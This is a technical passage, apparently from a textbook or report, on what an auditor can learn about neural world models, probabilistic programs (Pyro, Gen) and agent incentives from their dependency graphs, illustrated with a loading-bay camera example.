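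Hafner and colleagues trained PlaNet on six control tasks with the full model, with only the random state, and with only the recurrent network. Both parts mattered on all six tasks. Without the random state, the agent did not learn at all. With only the random state, the version that keeps the simple chain, it did worse than the full model. The recurrent network's memory helps in one task, for example, because the camera is fixed and a cart with a pole on it can roll out of view.

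### State-space layers are something else

The name "state-space model" also refers to layers such as S4 and Mamba, now used in many sequence-processing networks. Such a layer updates a state by a rule of the form $h_t=Ah_{t-1}+Bu_t$ and outputs a linear function of $h_t$. In Mamba, some of the matrices vary with the input. The rule resembles a Kalman filter's dynamics without the noise. Because there is no noise, the inputs determine the state exactly, and there is no posterior to infer.

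Girin and colleagues make the same comparison between recurrent networks and probabilistic state-space models, whose diagrams are identical except that the recurrent network's state is deterministic and the state-space model's is random. Zhao and Linderman accordingly list state-space layers, along with transformers and convolutional networks, as possible components of an inference network. Both meanings of "state-space model" can apply within one system, as in *Hieros* (2023), which builds a Dreamer-style world model with state-space sequence layers. An auditor who finds the term in a system's documentation should check whether the state has a probability distribution, because otherwise the independences in this section don't apply.

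### How much of the graph do current world models keep?

PlaNet's successors, the Dreamer agents, train a policy network on imagined sequences instead of searching for actions at every step. All three generations kept the recurrent state-space model. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which describes the second generation, joins the recurrent state and a sample of z into one "model state". The third, from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), changed the recurrent network and much of the training procedure, but its equations, as written out in *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024), have the same form as PlaNet's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this design as a common structure for world models, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses the third Dreamer as its representative example.

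In all these agents, the predicted image and the predicted reward are separate outputs of the same state. They form a fork, so given $h_t$ and $z_t$ the reward does not depend on the image. This matters to an auditor who tries to understand a plan by watching decoded images of the imagined future. PlaNet plans without generating images, and its reward network may use details of the state that the decoder leaves out.

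*Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) describes two variants, TransDreamer and STORM, that replace the recurrent network with a transformer. A transformer can access the earlier states in its window directly instead of compressing them into one fixed-size vector. The whole window then separates past from future, so an auditor has to log all of it.

Dreamer 4 keeps less of the graph's structure. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, first train a network, the tokenizer, to compress video frames into continuous vectors. A transformer then predicts the vectors for each new frame from the earlier ones and the actions. The tokenizer computes these vectors directly from the frames, so they are not latent variables with a prior and a posterior. To predict a frame, the transformer starts from random noise and refines it in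 four passes. This procedure defines the distribution of the next frame, and the transformer doesn't output a mean or a variance. Between frames, the only arrows missing by design are those running backwards in time.

Hafner and colleagues also deliberately leave out a direct arrow from the task to the predicted frames. To turn the world model into an agent, they add "agent tokens", extra inputs that specify the task. The agent tokens can draw on the frames and actions, but a mask prevents every other part of the transformer from drawing on the agent tokens. The task can therefore influence the predicted frames only through the actions, and conditioning on the action blocks the chain task → action → next frame. An auditor can check this by reading the code, or by changing the task while holding the actions, earlier frames and random noise fixed, which should leave the predicted frames identical.

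The mask only controls what happens when the model runs. In the second phase of training, Hafner and colleagues fine-tune the same transformer on tasks, rewards and frame prediction together, so the choice of tasks can still shape the weights that predict frames. The missing arrow means that switching the task can't change the world model's predictions, but the tasks in its training data may have permanently biased them.

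Dreamer 4's new architecture helped it become the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Hafner and colleagues say that earlier world-model agents, including the third Dreamer, lacked the capacity to fit complex real-world data. If that is right, developers have a strong reason to prefer large transformers over explicit latent chains, and auditors will mostly find missing arrows where someone has added a mask.

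### What fits inside one node

Even when a model keeps the full chain, an auditor may learn very little from its graph, because each node can be a large vector. In PlaNet's graph, the single arrow from $h_t$ to $z_t$ stands for 6,000 possible influences of one number on another, and the arrow from $h_{t-1}$ to $h_t$ stands for another 40,000. The graph doesn't show which of them are real. PlaNet's choice of distribution does add a small amount of independence. Because $z_t$ is a Gaussian with no correlations, its 30 coordinates are independent given $h_t$. But each coordinate can depend on all 200 numbers in $h_t$, so an auditor can't use this independence to tell what any coordinate represents.

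Hafner and colleagues also trained a single PlaNet agent on all six tasks without telling it which one it faced. It solved them all but learned more slowly than agents trained on one task each. The agent had to infer the task from the images, so information about the task must be somewhere in its 230 numbers. The graph has no node for the task, so an auditor cannot use the graph to find out what the task affects.

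The loading-bay camera has the same problem if we rebuild it as a state-space model. Its original graph had no arrow from lighting to the alarm. If a single vector $z_t$ represents the whole scene and the alarm depends on $z_t$, the graph can't show that this arrow is missing. The new graph is still correct, but it can no longer express the auditor's question about lighting. Merging nodes can turn any model into a chain. In the extreme case, the state contains the entire history, and the model satisfies the Markov condition without ruling out any distribution over the observations.

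Some models split the state to get finer guarantees of independence. Suppose we divide a state of 30 numbers into six objects with five numbers each, and each object's next state depends only on its own current state. Then 150 of the 900 possible influences between coordinates remain, and the graph guarantees that one object never affects another. This suits objects that don't interact, such as cars in separate garages, better than cars on a road. If any two objects might collide, the model needs arrows between every pair, and the guarantee disappears. Only nearby objects actually interact, but a fixed graph can't show this because which objects are nearby changes from frame to frame.

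Johnson and colleagues' switching model of mouse behavior instead splits the dynamics into regimes, each representing an action. The next regime depends only on the current one, so with 30 regimes an auditor can read all 900 transition probabilities in a table. The graph also implies that, given the current action, the mouse's position has no effect on which action comes next, so a mouse in this model cannot start to turn because it has reached a wall. A modeller can fix this by adding an arrow from $z_{t-1}$ to $s_t$, but then loses the independence guarantee and the simple table, because the transition probabilities then depend on ten continuous numbers. The graph does not establish whether the regimes are identifiable, that is, whether the data determine them uniquely.

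## Can the graph be read off a Pyro or Gen program?

In the models discussed so far, someone drew a graph and then added the neural networks. The author of a probabilistic program writes ordinary code that makes random choices, and the graph follows from the code. Such a program can express models that no fixed diagram can, such as a model of a scene with an unknown number of objects. But an auditor may receive several hundred lines of Python and no graph.

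### The camera as a program

Pyro is a Python library for probabilistic programs, first developed at Uber on top of the neural-network library PyTorch. In Pyro, the loading-bay camera takes a few lines:

```python
def camera(images, alarms):
    with pyro.plate("frames", len(images)):
        T = pyro.sample("T", dist.Categorical(type_probs))
        L = pyro.sample("L", dist.Normal(0, 1))
        mean, sd = image_net(T, L)
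        pyro.sample("Y", dist.Normal(mean, sd).to_event(1), obs=images)
        pyro.sample("A", dist.Bernoulli(alarm_net(T)), obs=alarms)
```

Each call to `pyro.sample` is a sample statement, which has a name and a distribution and returns a random value that later lines can use. Since `image_net` and `alarm_net` are neural networks, Y and A have neural conditionals. The `obs` argument fixes a variable to the recorded data, and `to_event(1)` groups the pixels of an image into one variable. The plate declares that everything inside it repeats independently, here once per frame.

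A trace records one run of the program as a set of names and values. Pyro computes the probability of a trace by multiplying the probabilities from all its sample statements. For each camera frame, this gives the same product of four conditionals as the graph.

For inference, the modeller writes a second program, called the guide, which samples the latent variables T and L under the same names. A network usually computes the guide's distributions from the image, so the guide is an inference network written as a program.

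An auditor can find this program's graph by reading the code. The lighting variable L appears only in the call to `image_net`, so the graph has no arrow from L to the alarm. Tracing dependencies gets harder when values pass through helper functions and loops spread over many files.

### Generative functions in Gen

Gen, which researchers at MIT developed for Julia, represents a model as a generative function, an object with standard operations such as running the model, computing the probability of given choices, or changing some choices in an earlier run and updating the rest. Running a generative function produces a trace directly, whereas Pyro uses a separate tool to record one. Gen's trace contains the arguments, the random choices, the return value and the log-probability, and inference algorithms work by editing traces. If one generative function calls another, Gen puts the inner function's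 choices under a label in the outer one, so the names of the choices form a tree.

Gen also has a static modelling language, which Böck and Cito (2025), in *Static Factorisation of Probabilistic Programs With User-Labelled Sample Statements and While Loops*, describe as a subset of Gen without control statements (no `if` and no loops). Gen represents a function written in this language internally as a graph, so an auditor can get the graph without running the function. Instead of loops, the programmer uses combinators. Map applies a function to each item separately, and Unfold feeds the result of each step into the next, as in a state-space model.

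The programmer therefore has to declare the structure. A Gen model with arbitrary Julia control flow has no such graph, so the auditor faces the same problem as with Pyro.

### How Pyro recovers a graph from one run

Pyro's *Inference utilities* include `get_dependencies`, which lists the variables that each variable depends on, and `render_model`, which draws a diagram. Both keep track of the random choices that went into each value. In the source code of Pyro, the procedure is roughly this:

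1. Pyro runs the program once.
2. Whenever a sample statement returns a value, Pyro tags the value with the variable's name and removes any earlier tags.
3. Tensor operations pass tags on. If a network takes T and L as inputs, its output carries both tags.
4. Pyro computes the log-probability of each variable and reads off the tags. These are the variable's parents.

The documentation works through a model with four variables. The program draws a and b independently and uses them as the mean and standard deviation of c. It then observes d, a noisy reading of c. Leaving out the trivial dependence of each variable on itself, `get_dependencies` returns:

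| Variable | Parents in the model | Dependences in the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| a | none | b, c |
| b | none | c |
| c | a, b | d |
| d (observed) | c | |

The log-probability of d carries only the tag of c, because Pyro removed the tags of a and b when it sampled c. Without this step, the table would list a and b as parents of d, and the chain through c would disappear.

For the posterior column, Pyro reverses the arrows and then links a to b, because they meet at the collider c and the observed d carries information about c. The column gives one valid factorization of the posterior, $p(c\mid d)\,p(b\mid c)\,p(a\mid b,c)$, so the entry for b does not need to include a.

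For the camera program, this procedure gives T and L as the parents of Y, and T as the only parent of A, which matches the graph drawn by hand.

### Arrows that should not be there

A tag records that a value went into a computation, but not whether it affected the result. Suppose an engineer gives `alarm_net` both T and L as inputs, and training sets every weight on L to zero. Lighting then has no effect on the alarm, but its tag reaches the output, so Pyro still lists L as a parent of A.

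The same happens if the program packs T and L into one tensor and later slices out only T. Each tensor has a single set of tags, so the slice keeps the tags for both variables. For the same reason, tracking cannot separate the coordinates of a latent vector that comes from a single sample statement.

The posterior column can also contain false links, because Pyro assumes that every latent variable is eventually observed, at least indirectly, according to a comment in the source code. If nothing downstream of c were observed, a and b would stay independent, but Pyro would still link them.

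False arrows hide independences that the model guarantees, so an auditor who trusts the output will be too cautious, but will not wrongly conclude that two variables are independent.

### Arrows that go missing

Missing arrows are more dangerous. Suppose the program handles one frame at a time and uses a Python `if` to set the alarm probability to 0.1 when L is below zero and to 0.9 otherwise, so lighting changes the alarm rate ninefold. Pyro would find no arrow from L to A, because the `if` reduces L to a plain true or false, which carries no tag, and 0.1 and 0.9 are constants. If the engineer writes the same rule as `torch.where(L < 0, 0.1, 0.9)`, a tensor operation, the tag passes through and the arrow appears, even though the distribution is the same.

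Böck and Cito note this weakness in a related part of Pyro, a training method that tracks dependences to reduce gradient noise. The method cannot handle dependences through control flow. Converting a tensor into an ordinary Python number also loses the tag.

Both tools can also miss arrows from observed variables. Suppose the engineer decides that the alarm should also depend on the image, and passes `images` to `alarm_net`. `render_model` would draw no arrow from Y to A, because the tag for Y is on the value that `pyro.sample` returns, not on the function's argument. Using the returned value would fix the diagram but not the output of `get_dependencies`, which lists only latent parents because it describes the model after conditioning on the data. Its table would still give T as the alarm's only parent, even though lighting affects the image and the image now affects the alarm.

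Pyro also doesn't check that the frames in a plate are independent. If `image_net` uses batch normalization, which rescales values by their average over all frames, the lighting in one frame affects the predicted image in another. `get_dependencies` never records such a cross-frame link between two variables in the same plate, because the programmer has declared the frames independent.

NumPyro, a version of Pyro built on the numerical library JAX, traces the program with placeholders that have a shape but no values. A Python `if` cannot test a placeholder, so JAX normally stops with an error, which is safer for an auditor than a graph with a missing arrow. `render_model` does not support `scan`, the usual JAX construct for time series, so the documentation suggests a Python loop instead.

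### When the variables change from run to run

Attend-Infer-Repeat, which Eslami and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a model of images that contain an unknown number of objects. To generate an image, it decides how many objects there are, draws an appearance and a position for each, uses a network to paint each object, and adds the results together. The inference network works in the opposite direction, attending to one object at a time and deciding whether there is another. The generative part looks like this in simplified form:

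```python
def add_objects(canvas, t=0):
    more = pyro.sample(f"more_{t}", dist.Bernoulli(0.4))
    if more == 0:
        return canvas
    what = pyro.sample(f"what_{t}", what_prior)
    where = pyro.sample(f"where_{t}", where_prior)
    return add_objects(canvas + place(object_net(what), where), t + 1)

def scene(image):
    canvas = add_objects(blank)
    pyro.sample("image", dist.Normal(canvas, 0.3).to_event(2), obs=image)
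```

A run with n objects has 3n + 2 random variables, so an empty scene has two and a scene with two objects has eight. With these numbers, 60% of runs produce an empty scene. If `get_dependencies` uses such a run, it returns two variables, `more_0` and `image`, with no arrow between them.

Calling the function again may not help, because Pyro restores the state of the random-number generator after each call. The next call therefore repeats the same run unless something else has used random numbers in between. An auditor should set a new seed before every call and combine the arrows from all the runs. `render_model` accepts several sets of arguments, but the code that merges the results keeps only the arrows from the first run.

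The `more` variables would have no arrows even after a thousand runs, because they act only through an `if`. The recovered graph therefore shows no connection between the number of objects and the image, even though that number is one of the main things the model is supposed to infer.

One remedy is to rewrite the program with a fixed maximum number of objects, say three, and multiply each painted object by a presence variable that is 0 or 1. Every run then has the same ten variables, and the presence variables affect the image through arithmetic that Pyro can track. However, the model can't represent a fourth object.

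*Rethinking Variational Inference for Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) instead splits a program of this kind into sub-programs, each with a fixed set of variables, and automatically builds a separate guide for each. The scene program would have one sub-program for each possible number of objects. This also helps an auditor, because each sub-program can have an ordinary graph, but the list of graphs is infinite unless someone sets a maximum number of objects.

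### Analysing the code without running it

A static analysis examines the source code instead of a run, so it can cover every branch. For each sample statement, Böck and Cito's method collects all the random choices that could affect it. It starts from the values in the statement and works backwards through every assignment that could have produced them. It also includes the conditions that decide whether each assignment, or the sample statement itself, runs. So for the alarm rule with the Python `if`, it would find the dependence on lighting that Pyro misses.

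Böck and Cito prove that changing a choice that is not on a statement's list cannot change that statement's contribution to the probability. They also prove that a program with K sample statements always has K such contributions, even if a loop creates an unlimited number of variables.

These contributions form a directed acyclic graph if the program has no loops and every sample statement has its own fixed name, but not in every program. Böck and Cito give a counterexample in which a hurricane hits two cities in random order, and damage in the first city affects how well the second prepares. Each run has an acyclic graph, but combining the graphs for both orders creates a cycle: preparation in city 0 → damage in city 0 → preparation in city 1 → damage in city 1 → preparation in city 0. In such cases, the general result is an undirected graph, which cannot express the independence of two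 causes of a collider.

The analysis can also produce false arrows. If both branches of an `if` set a variable to 1, it still lists the condition as a cause. It is less accurate with loops. In a hidden Markov model (a state-space model with discrete states), each state directly affects only the next one, but the analysis draws an arrow from each state to every later one.

Böck and Cito measured how this affects the speed of an inference algorithm that changes one variable at a time and recomputes only the affected contributions. One step took 34 microseconds with no use of structure and 24 with the analysis. When they wrote out the loop as fifty copies of its body, the analysis found the true structure and a step took 2.6 microseconds. An auditor of a deep state-space model could write out its loop in the same way to recover the separation of past and future, provided the number of steps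 is fixed.

The method works on a small research language that resembles a subset of Gen and Pyro, so an auditor can't run it directly on a Pyro file. Böck and Cito tested it on 16 programs, only five of which had a fixed number of variables and a fixed structure.

### Conditional independence as a type check

*Conditional independence by typing* (Gorinova, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) proves conditional independences with a type system, the kind of check that stops a programmer from adding a number to a piece of text. The programs are written in SlicStan, a variant of the statistical language Stan, and can include `if` statements and `for` loops. Each variable gets one of three levels. Information may flow from level 1 to levels 2 and 3, but not between 2 and 3. If the program passes the check, the level 2 variables are independent of the level 3 variables, given those at level 1.

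In the camera example, we can put lighting at level 2, the alarm at level 3, and the object type and image at level 1. The image statement then combines levels 1 and 2, and the alarm statement combines levels 1 and 3. Both combinations are allowed, so lighting and the alarm are independent given the object type and the image. The levels of all a function's inputs determine the level of its output, so the proof holds for any weights in the two networks. If `alarm_net` also received the lighting as an input, the check would fail, even if the lighting had no effect on its output.

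The theorem covers only independences that involve every variable in the program. Gorinova and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ both affect $x_3$, which affects $x_4$ and $x_5$. Their system can derive every independence in this model except that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent when no other variable is known.

The auditor's original question about the camera has the same form, because it is about whether lighting affects the alarm when neither the object nor the image is known. Here we can avoid the limit by deleting the image statement. No other statement uses the image, so this doesn't change the distribution of the remaining variables. In the shorter program, lighting can have level 2 while the object type and the alarm have level 3, and the check proves that lighting is independent of both.

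### Checking that the guide fits the model

Other static methods check that the guide can produce the same latent values as the model, a requirement called matching support. Suppose the model draws a noise level from a distribution over positive numbers, but the guide draws it from a Gaussian. The guide will sometimes propose a negative noise level, which has probability zero under the model. The ELBO includes the logarithm of that probability, so it becomes minus infinity.

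Lee and colleagues developed a static analysis in 2020 to rule out such errors in Pyro guides. According to Wang, Hoffmann and Reps in *Sound Probabilistic Inference via Guide Types* (2021), it is meant to prove that the model and guide have matching support and that some differentiability conditions hold. It handles tensor operations and plates, but not programs in which a condition determines which random choices occur. That excludes the scene program above, although a version with a fixed maximum avoids this particular obstacle.

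Lew and colleagues' trace types describe the random choices a program can make. They cover unbounded loops and some random branches, but not general recursion, which the scene program uses. Wang, Hoffmann and Reps designed guide types to make matching supports explicit in programs with more complex control flow.

Matching support is a much weaker property than having the right dependences. A guide for the camera can pass all these checks while sampling T and L independently given the image, even though the collider at Y usually makes them dependent in the true posterior.

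## What can an auditor conclude from the graph alone?

If a graph is correct, meaning that every network receives exactly the parents shown, an auditor can prove that some variables are independent in the model without inspecting the networks. Proving that one variable affects another usually requires numerical information about the networks, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

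### Guarantees that hold for every network

The main tool is a 1988 theorem that *d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, 2013) restates and turns into an algorithm. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, then X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that factorizes according to the graph. This first half of the theorem is called soundness. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) states it for conditionals of any form, over discrete or continuous variables or a mixture of both, so neural conditionals need no separate proof.

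The camera shows why the networks don't matter. To get the joint distribution of lighting and alarm, we sum the product of the four conditionals over all object types and images:

$$p(L,A)=p(L)\sum_T p(T)\,p(A\mid T)\sum_Y p(Y\mid T,L)=p(L)\,p(A)$$

The last sum equals one because the probabilities of all possible images add up to one, whatever the decoder's weights are. The decoder, which was the only factor linking lighting to anything else, therefore drops out of the formula.

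This guarantee holds even if someone retrains the network, makes it larger, or chooses weights to defeat the audit. It fails if the inputs change, for example if an engineer adds lighting as an input to the alarm network.

The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the graph, so checking them one by one is impractical in large graphs. Geiger and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need to list the paths. It finds every variable that d-separation makes independent of a given one, in time proportional to the number of arrows.

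### What an open path leaves undecided

The second half of the theorem is completeness, which means that if a path between X and Y stays open, at least one choice of conditionals makes them dependent. No other rule could therefore find more independences from the graph alone. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 2013) adds that for every graph, some distribution has exactly the independences that d-separation finds.

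A model may contain independences that its graph does not show. *Bayes-Ball* (Shachter, 2013) describes a contest in which a player wins a prize if two fair coins match. Arrows run from both coins to the prize, yet learning how one coin landed leaves the chance of winning at one half. An auditor who tested the coins one at a time would find no dependence between either coin and the prize, although together the coins determine it. Independences guaranteed by the graph do extend to pairs, because a graph that separates the prize from each of two variables also separates it from both together.

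Effects along different paths can also cancel. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, opening a window lets in cold air but also makes the thermostat turn up the heating, which offsets the cold exactly. The window and the room temperature are then independent despite two open paths between them.

Such exact coincidences are rare in simple models. In 1995, Meek showed that if we fill a discrete network's tables with random numbers, the probability of any independence beyond those implied by the graph is zero (*Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks*, Meek, 2013). Boeken and colleagues extend this to many other families of conditional distributions, under regularity conditions.

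These results do not automatically apply to the weights of a neural network. Suppose the alarm network uses lighting only through a hidden unit that outputs $\max(0,\,wL+b)$, where L is 0 by day and 1 by night. If b is −2 and w is below 2, the unit outputs zero by day and by night, and small changes to the weights do not alter this. Because this holds over a whole region of weights, random weights have a real chance of producing an arrow with no effect.

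Dependences that are almost zero cause more trouble in practice. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how often a random linear Gaussian model has at least one dependence that the graph permits but whose correlation is below a small threshold. The share of such models can be large even with ten variables, an average of two neighbours each and a threshold of 0.01. An auditor who finds no correlation in the data therefore cannot conclude that an arrow is missing.

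### What the missing arrows guarantee

All the graph's guarantees come from its missing arrows. Some set of other variables separates two variables exactly when no arrow joins them, and the parents of whichever variable comes later in the ordering are one such set. The camera's four variables allow six arrows, and the three between T and L, L and A, and Y and A are missing. A fully connected graph, such as the three-variable one that Uhler and colleagues use as their first example, guarantees no independence.

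A missing arrow rules out only a direct effect. If people came to the loading bay mostly by day, the graph would need an arrow from lighting (L) to object type (T), and lighting would be related to the alarm (A) through the object type. Suppose the alarm sounds with probability 0.9 for a person and 0.1 for a cat, and that people make up 80% of objects by day and 20% by night, with cats making up the rest. The alarm rate would be 0.74 by day and 0.26 by night, even though the graph has no arrow from L to A. The auditor could then certify only that lighting makes no difference to the alarm for a given type of object.

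### The camera in numbers

Return to the original graph, and let T and L be fair coin flips: the object is a person or a cat, and it is day or night. The alarm probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1. The image is either a blob or a clear picture, with these probabilities of a blob:

| | Person | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Night | 0.6 | 0.6 |

By day, a cat is three times as likely as a person to produce a blob, so a blob by day is a person with probability 0.25. The alarm probability is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. By night, a blob is equally likely to be either, which gives 0.5. The same calculation for clear pictures completes the table of alarm probabilities:

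| | Blob | Clear picture | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Night | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The auditor can certify from the graph that the two entries in the last column are equal and will stay equal after any retraining. The graph also guarantees that the alarm rate for people is the same by day and by night, and the same for blobs and clear pictures. The graph does not give the rates themselves, so an alarm that never sounds would meet both guarantees.

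The auditor cannot certify that the alarm rate among blurred images is the same by day and by night, and in this example the rates differ. Suppose someone checks the guarantee on a log that contains only blurred images, perhaps because the clear ones went to another team. They would find alarm rates of 0.3 and 0.5 and report a violation, although the model is consistent with the graph. Selecting cases by their image means conditioning on the collider, so the test has to use all images or compare cases with the same object type.

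The auditor also cannot certify from the graph that the rates among blobs differ. If cats by day produced blobs with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3, the graph would be the same, but the image would never help to tell a person from a cat, and every entry in the table would be 0.5.

### Which answers can a new network change?

Engineers often replace one network and keep the rest, so an auditor needs to know which earlier findings still hold. Geiger and colleagues treat the parameters of a conditional distribution as an extra parent of its node. If this parent is d-separated from the variable the auditor is asking about, changing the parameters cannot affect the answer.

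Shachter's Bayes-Ball algorithm finds the conditionals that might matter in a single search. An imaginary ball starts at the variable of interest and moves by these rules:

- If it reaches an unobserved random node from a child, it goes on to all the node's parents and children.
- If it reaches an unobserved node from a parent, it goes on to the children only.
- If it reaches an observed node from a parent, it bounces back to all the parents.
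- If it reaches an observed node from a child, it stops.

A conditional can matter only if the ball leaves its node in the direction of the parents, even when the node has none. The starting node counts as one that the ball reached from a child. For the camera, this gives:

| Question | Conditionals that can change the answer |
|---|---|
| How often does the alarm sound? | T, A |
| How often does it sound for people? | A |
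| How often does it sound by night? | T, A |
| How often does it sound for blobs by night? | T, Y, A |
| How often does it sound for blobs? | T, L, Y, A |
| How likely is a blob to be a person? | T, L, Y |

If engineers replace only the decoder, the auditor can keep all findings about alarm rates by object type or lighting, but has to redo those that involve the image. Replacing the alarm network cannot change what a blob implies about the object.

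The method assumes that the other conditionals stay fixed. Joint training adjusts all the weights, so the auditor should confirm that the other networks' weights have not changed before relying on the table.

World models need one more rule because their recurrent state is deterministic. Shachter treats a deterministic node as observed once all its parents are known, and an unobserved one never passes a ball from one child to another. His algorithm also fixes an earlier method's error in finding which conditional distributions matter when some nodes are deterministic.

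### How much information can a node pass?

Sometimes an auditor cannot show that two variables are independent but can put an upper limit on how strongly they depend on each other. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. If all the influence between X and Y passes through a node Z, their mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of Z, which is the uncertainty about its value. Entropy is highest when all values are equally likely, so a node with K values can pass at most $\log_2 K$ bits.

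*Entropic Inequality Constraints from e-separation Relations in Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Finkelstein, Zjawin and colleagues, 2021) proves related limits for graphs with hidden common causes. Their exact form depends on which variables are downstream of the node, but the auditor always has to find a bottleneck that every open path crosses.

In the camera model, the image and the alarm are connected only through the object type, which has two values, so they can share at most one bit of information. With the numbers above, they share about 0.005 bits, which shows that the limit may be far above the actual amount.

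The limit is more useful for world models with discrete latent variables. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* replaced the Gaussian latent variables of earlier Dreamer agents with categorical ones. *DreamingV2* (2022) uses a similar format, with 32 variables of 32 values each. Each variable can carry up to five bits, so the latent state can carry up to 160 bits per step. A 64-by-64 greyscale image at eight bits per pixel takes 32,768 bits, about 200 times as much.

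The other paths determine whether this limits the whole system. In a recurrent state-space model, the decoder also receives the recurrent state, so the 160 bits limit only what the current image can add. If images can reach the recurrent state only through the latent variables, as in PlaNet, then after 50 steps that state can hold at most 8,000 bits about them, beyond what the actions reveal.

*DreamFormer* (2026), a world model for robot arms, has a tighter bottleneck of 64 variables with 32 possible values each, or 320 bits in total. Its decoders receive nothing else, so they must reconstruct both of the robot's camera views from the same bits.

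If a node can pass on at most 160 bits, an auditor could rule out that it passes on a detailed photograph, but not that it passes on a single sensitive fact. Whether it is day or night, for example, takes only one bit to encode.

For real-valued nodes, the graph gives no comparable limit, because a single real number can encode any amount of data in its digits. Computers store numbers with finite precision, which does impose a limit, but it is too high to help much, since a vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 16,384 bits.

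Noise does impose a limit. *GRIP* (2026), which passes reasoning steps through a deliberately noisy vector of four numbers, uses the standard formula for a Gaussian channel:

$$\text{bits}\le\frac{d}{2}\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{P}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates, $P$ is the average power of the signal and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. For a 30-number state like PlaNet's, the limit is 15 bits if the signal and noise have equal power, but about 199 bits if the signal has 10,000 times the power of the noise. *GRIP* fixes the noise in advance. In most latent-variable models a network sets the noise, so an auditor would have to measure the trained model to find the limit and could not rely on the graph alone.

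Developers can add a discrete bottleneck, though this usually reduces performance somewhat. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (*Codebook Features*, 2023) replaced hidden vectors in language models with sums of a few entries from a fixed list. In a 24-layer model with eight entries per attention head (a component that moves information between words), next-token prediction accuracy fell from 50.5% to 46.7%. The main channel between layers remained continuous, so the bottleneck limited each head's output but not the network as a whole.

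### Auditing an agent's incentives

If the system is an agent that chooses actions, an auditor may also want to know which variables its training objective rewards it for responding to or influencing. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) answers this with a causal influence diagram, a directed acyclic graph in which some nodes are decisions and others are utilities, the quantities the agent tries to maximize. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent observes that variable before it acts. The decision has no conditional distribution until training supplies a policy, and the analysis assumes that this policy is optimal.

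The first step removes useless observations. An observation is useless if d-separation separates it from the utilities that the decision can affect, given the decision and the other observations. Deleting the arrows from these observations to the decision gives a reduced graph. Everitt and colleagues then give a test for each of four properties:

| Property of a variable X | The graph allows it only if |
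|---|---|
| Value of information: the agent would gain from knowing X before deciding | X would not be a useless observation if we added an arrow from X to the decision |
| Response incentive: every optimal policy responds to X | the reduced graph has a directed path from X to the decision |
| Value of control: the agent would gain from being able to set X | the reduced graph has a directed path from X to a utility |
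| Instrumental control incentive: the agent can raise its utility by influencing X | the full graph has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility |

The first test applies only to variables that the decision does not affect. Everitt and colleagues prove that all four tests are sound and complete, meaning that if a test's condition fails, no model with that graph has the property, and if it holds, at least one model does. As with d-separation, an auditor can use the graph to rule out an incentive but not to confirm one.

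Everitt and colleagues apply the tests to a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their diagram, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade, but gender does not. Gender is therefore a useless observation, and the predictor has no incentive to respond to it. Race has a path to the prediction through the school, so the graph admits a response incentive on race even though race is not an input. Removing the high school from the inputs removes this incentive.

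Everitt and colleagues' other example is a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. Posts can change a user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the path from decision through opinions to utility allows an incentive to manipulate users. They suggest rewarding predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. This removes the path from opinions to utility. The posts can still change opinions as a side effect, which the criterion does not cover.

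Suppose we treat the loading-bay alarm as a decision based only on the image, with a loss of one unit for each false alarm or missed person. The probability that a person is present is 0.44 for a blob and 0.54 for a clear picture, so the best policy is to sound the alarm only for clear pictures. These make up 80% of images by day and 40% by night. The alarm rate therefore depends on lighting, through the path lighting → image → alarm, although the original graph guaranteed that it would not.

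If missing a person carries a loss of two units instead, the best policy is always to sound the alarm, and lighting no longer matters. A light sensor would now lower the average loss from 0.5 to 0.475 by keeping the alarm silent for blobs in daylight. With equal losses, the same sensor would not lower the average. The diagram is identical in both cases, and only the losses determine which of the possible incentives is real.

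The approach has several limits, most of which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Their results cover a single decision, although this can represent the choice of a whole policy. The results do not measure how strong an incentive is, and a fixed diagram cannot easily represent causal relationships that change over time. All the criteria except the one for value of information also require the arrows to represent real causal relationships, which an auditor has to establish separately. Everitt and colleagues note that these relationships often follow from how developers designed the agent and its objective.

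The assumption of optimal behavior is especially important when auditing neural networks. The grade predictor has no incentive to use gender, but gender is still one of its inputs, and a network trained on limited data might use it anyway. Only removing that input would guarantee that changing an applicant's recorded gender leaves the prediction unchanged.

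## Does the inference network obey the graph?

Only the model, the distribution that generates objects, lighting, images and alarms, satisfies the graph by construction. A camera in use also involves the exact posterior over object type and lighting for a given image, and the inference network's approximation to that posterior, which is what runs in practice. The exact posterior has different independences from the model because observing the image, a collider, can make object type and lighting dependent. The inference network's dependences come from its design and training.

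### An alarm that acts on an inferred object

In the loading-bay model, the alarm depends on the true object type T. In a deployed camera, the alarm network receives an inferred type $\hat T$ instead, so lighting can influence the alarm along the chain L → Y → $\hat T$ → alarm.

This happens even if inference is perfect, as the alarm rates show when we reuse the image and alarm probabilities from the last section:

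| What the alarm network receives | Alarm rate by day | Alarm rate by night |
|---|---|---|
| The true object type | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The more probable type, given the image | 0.74 | 0.42 |
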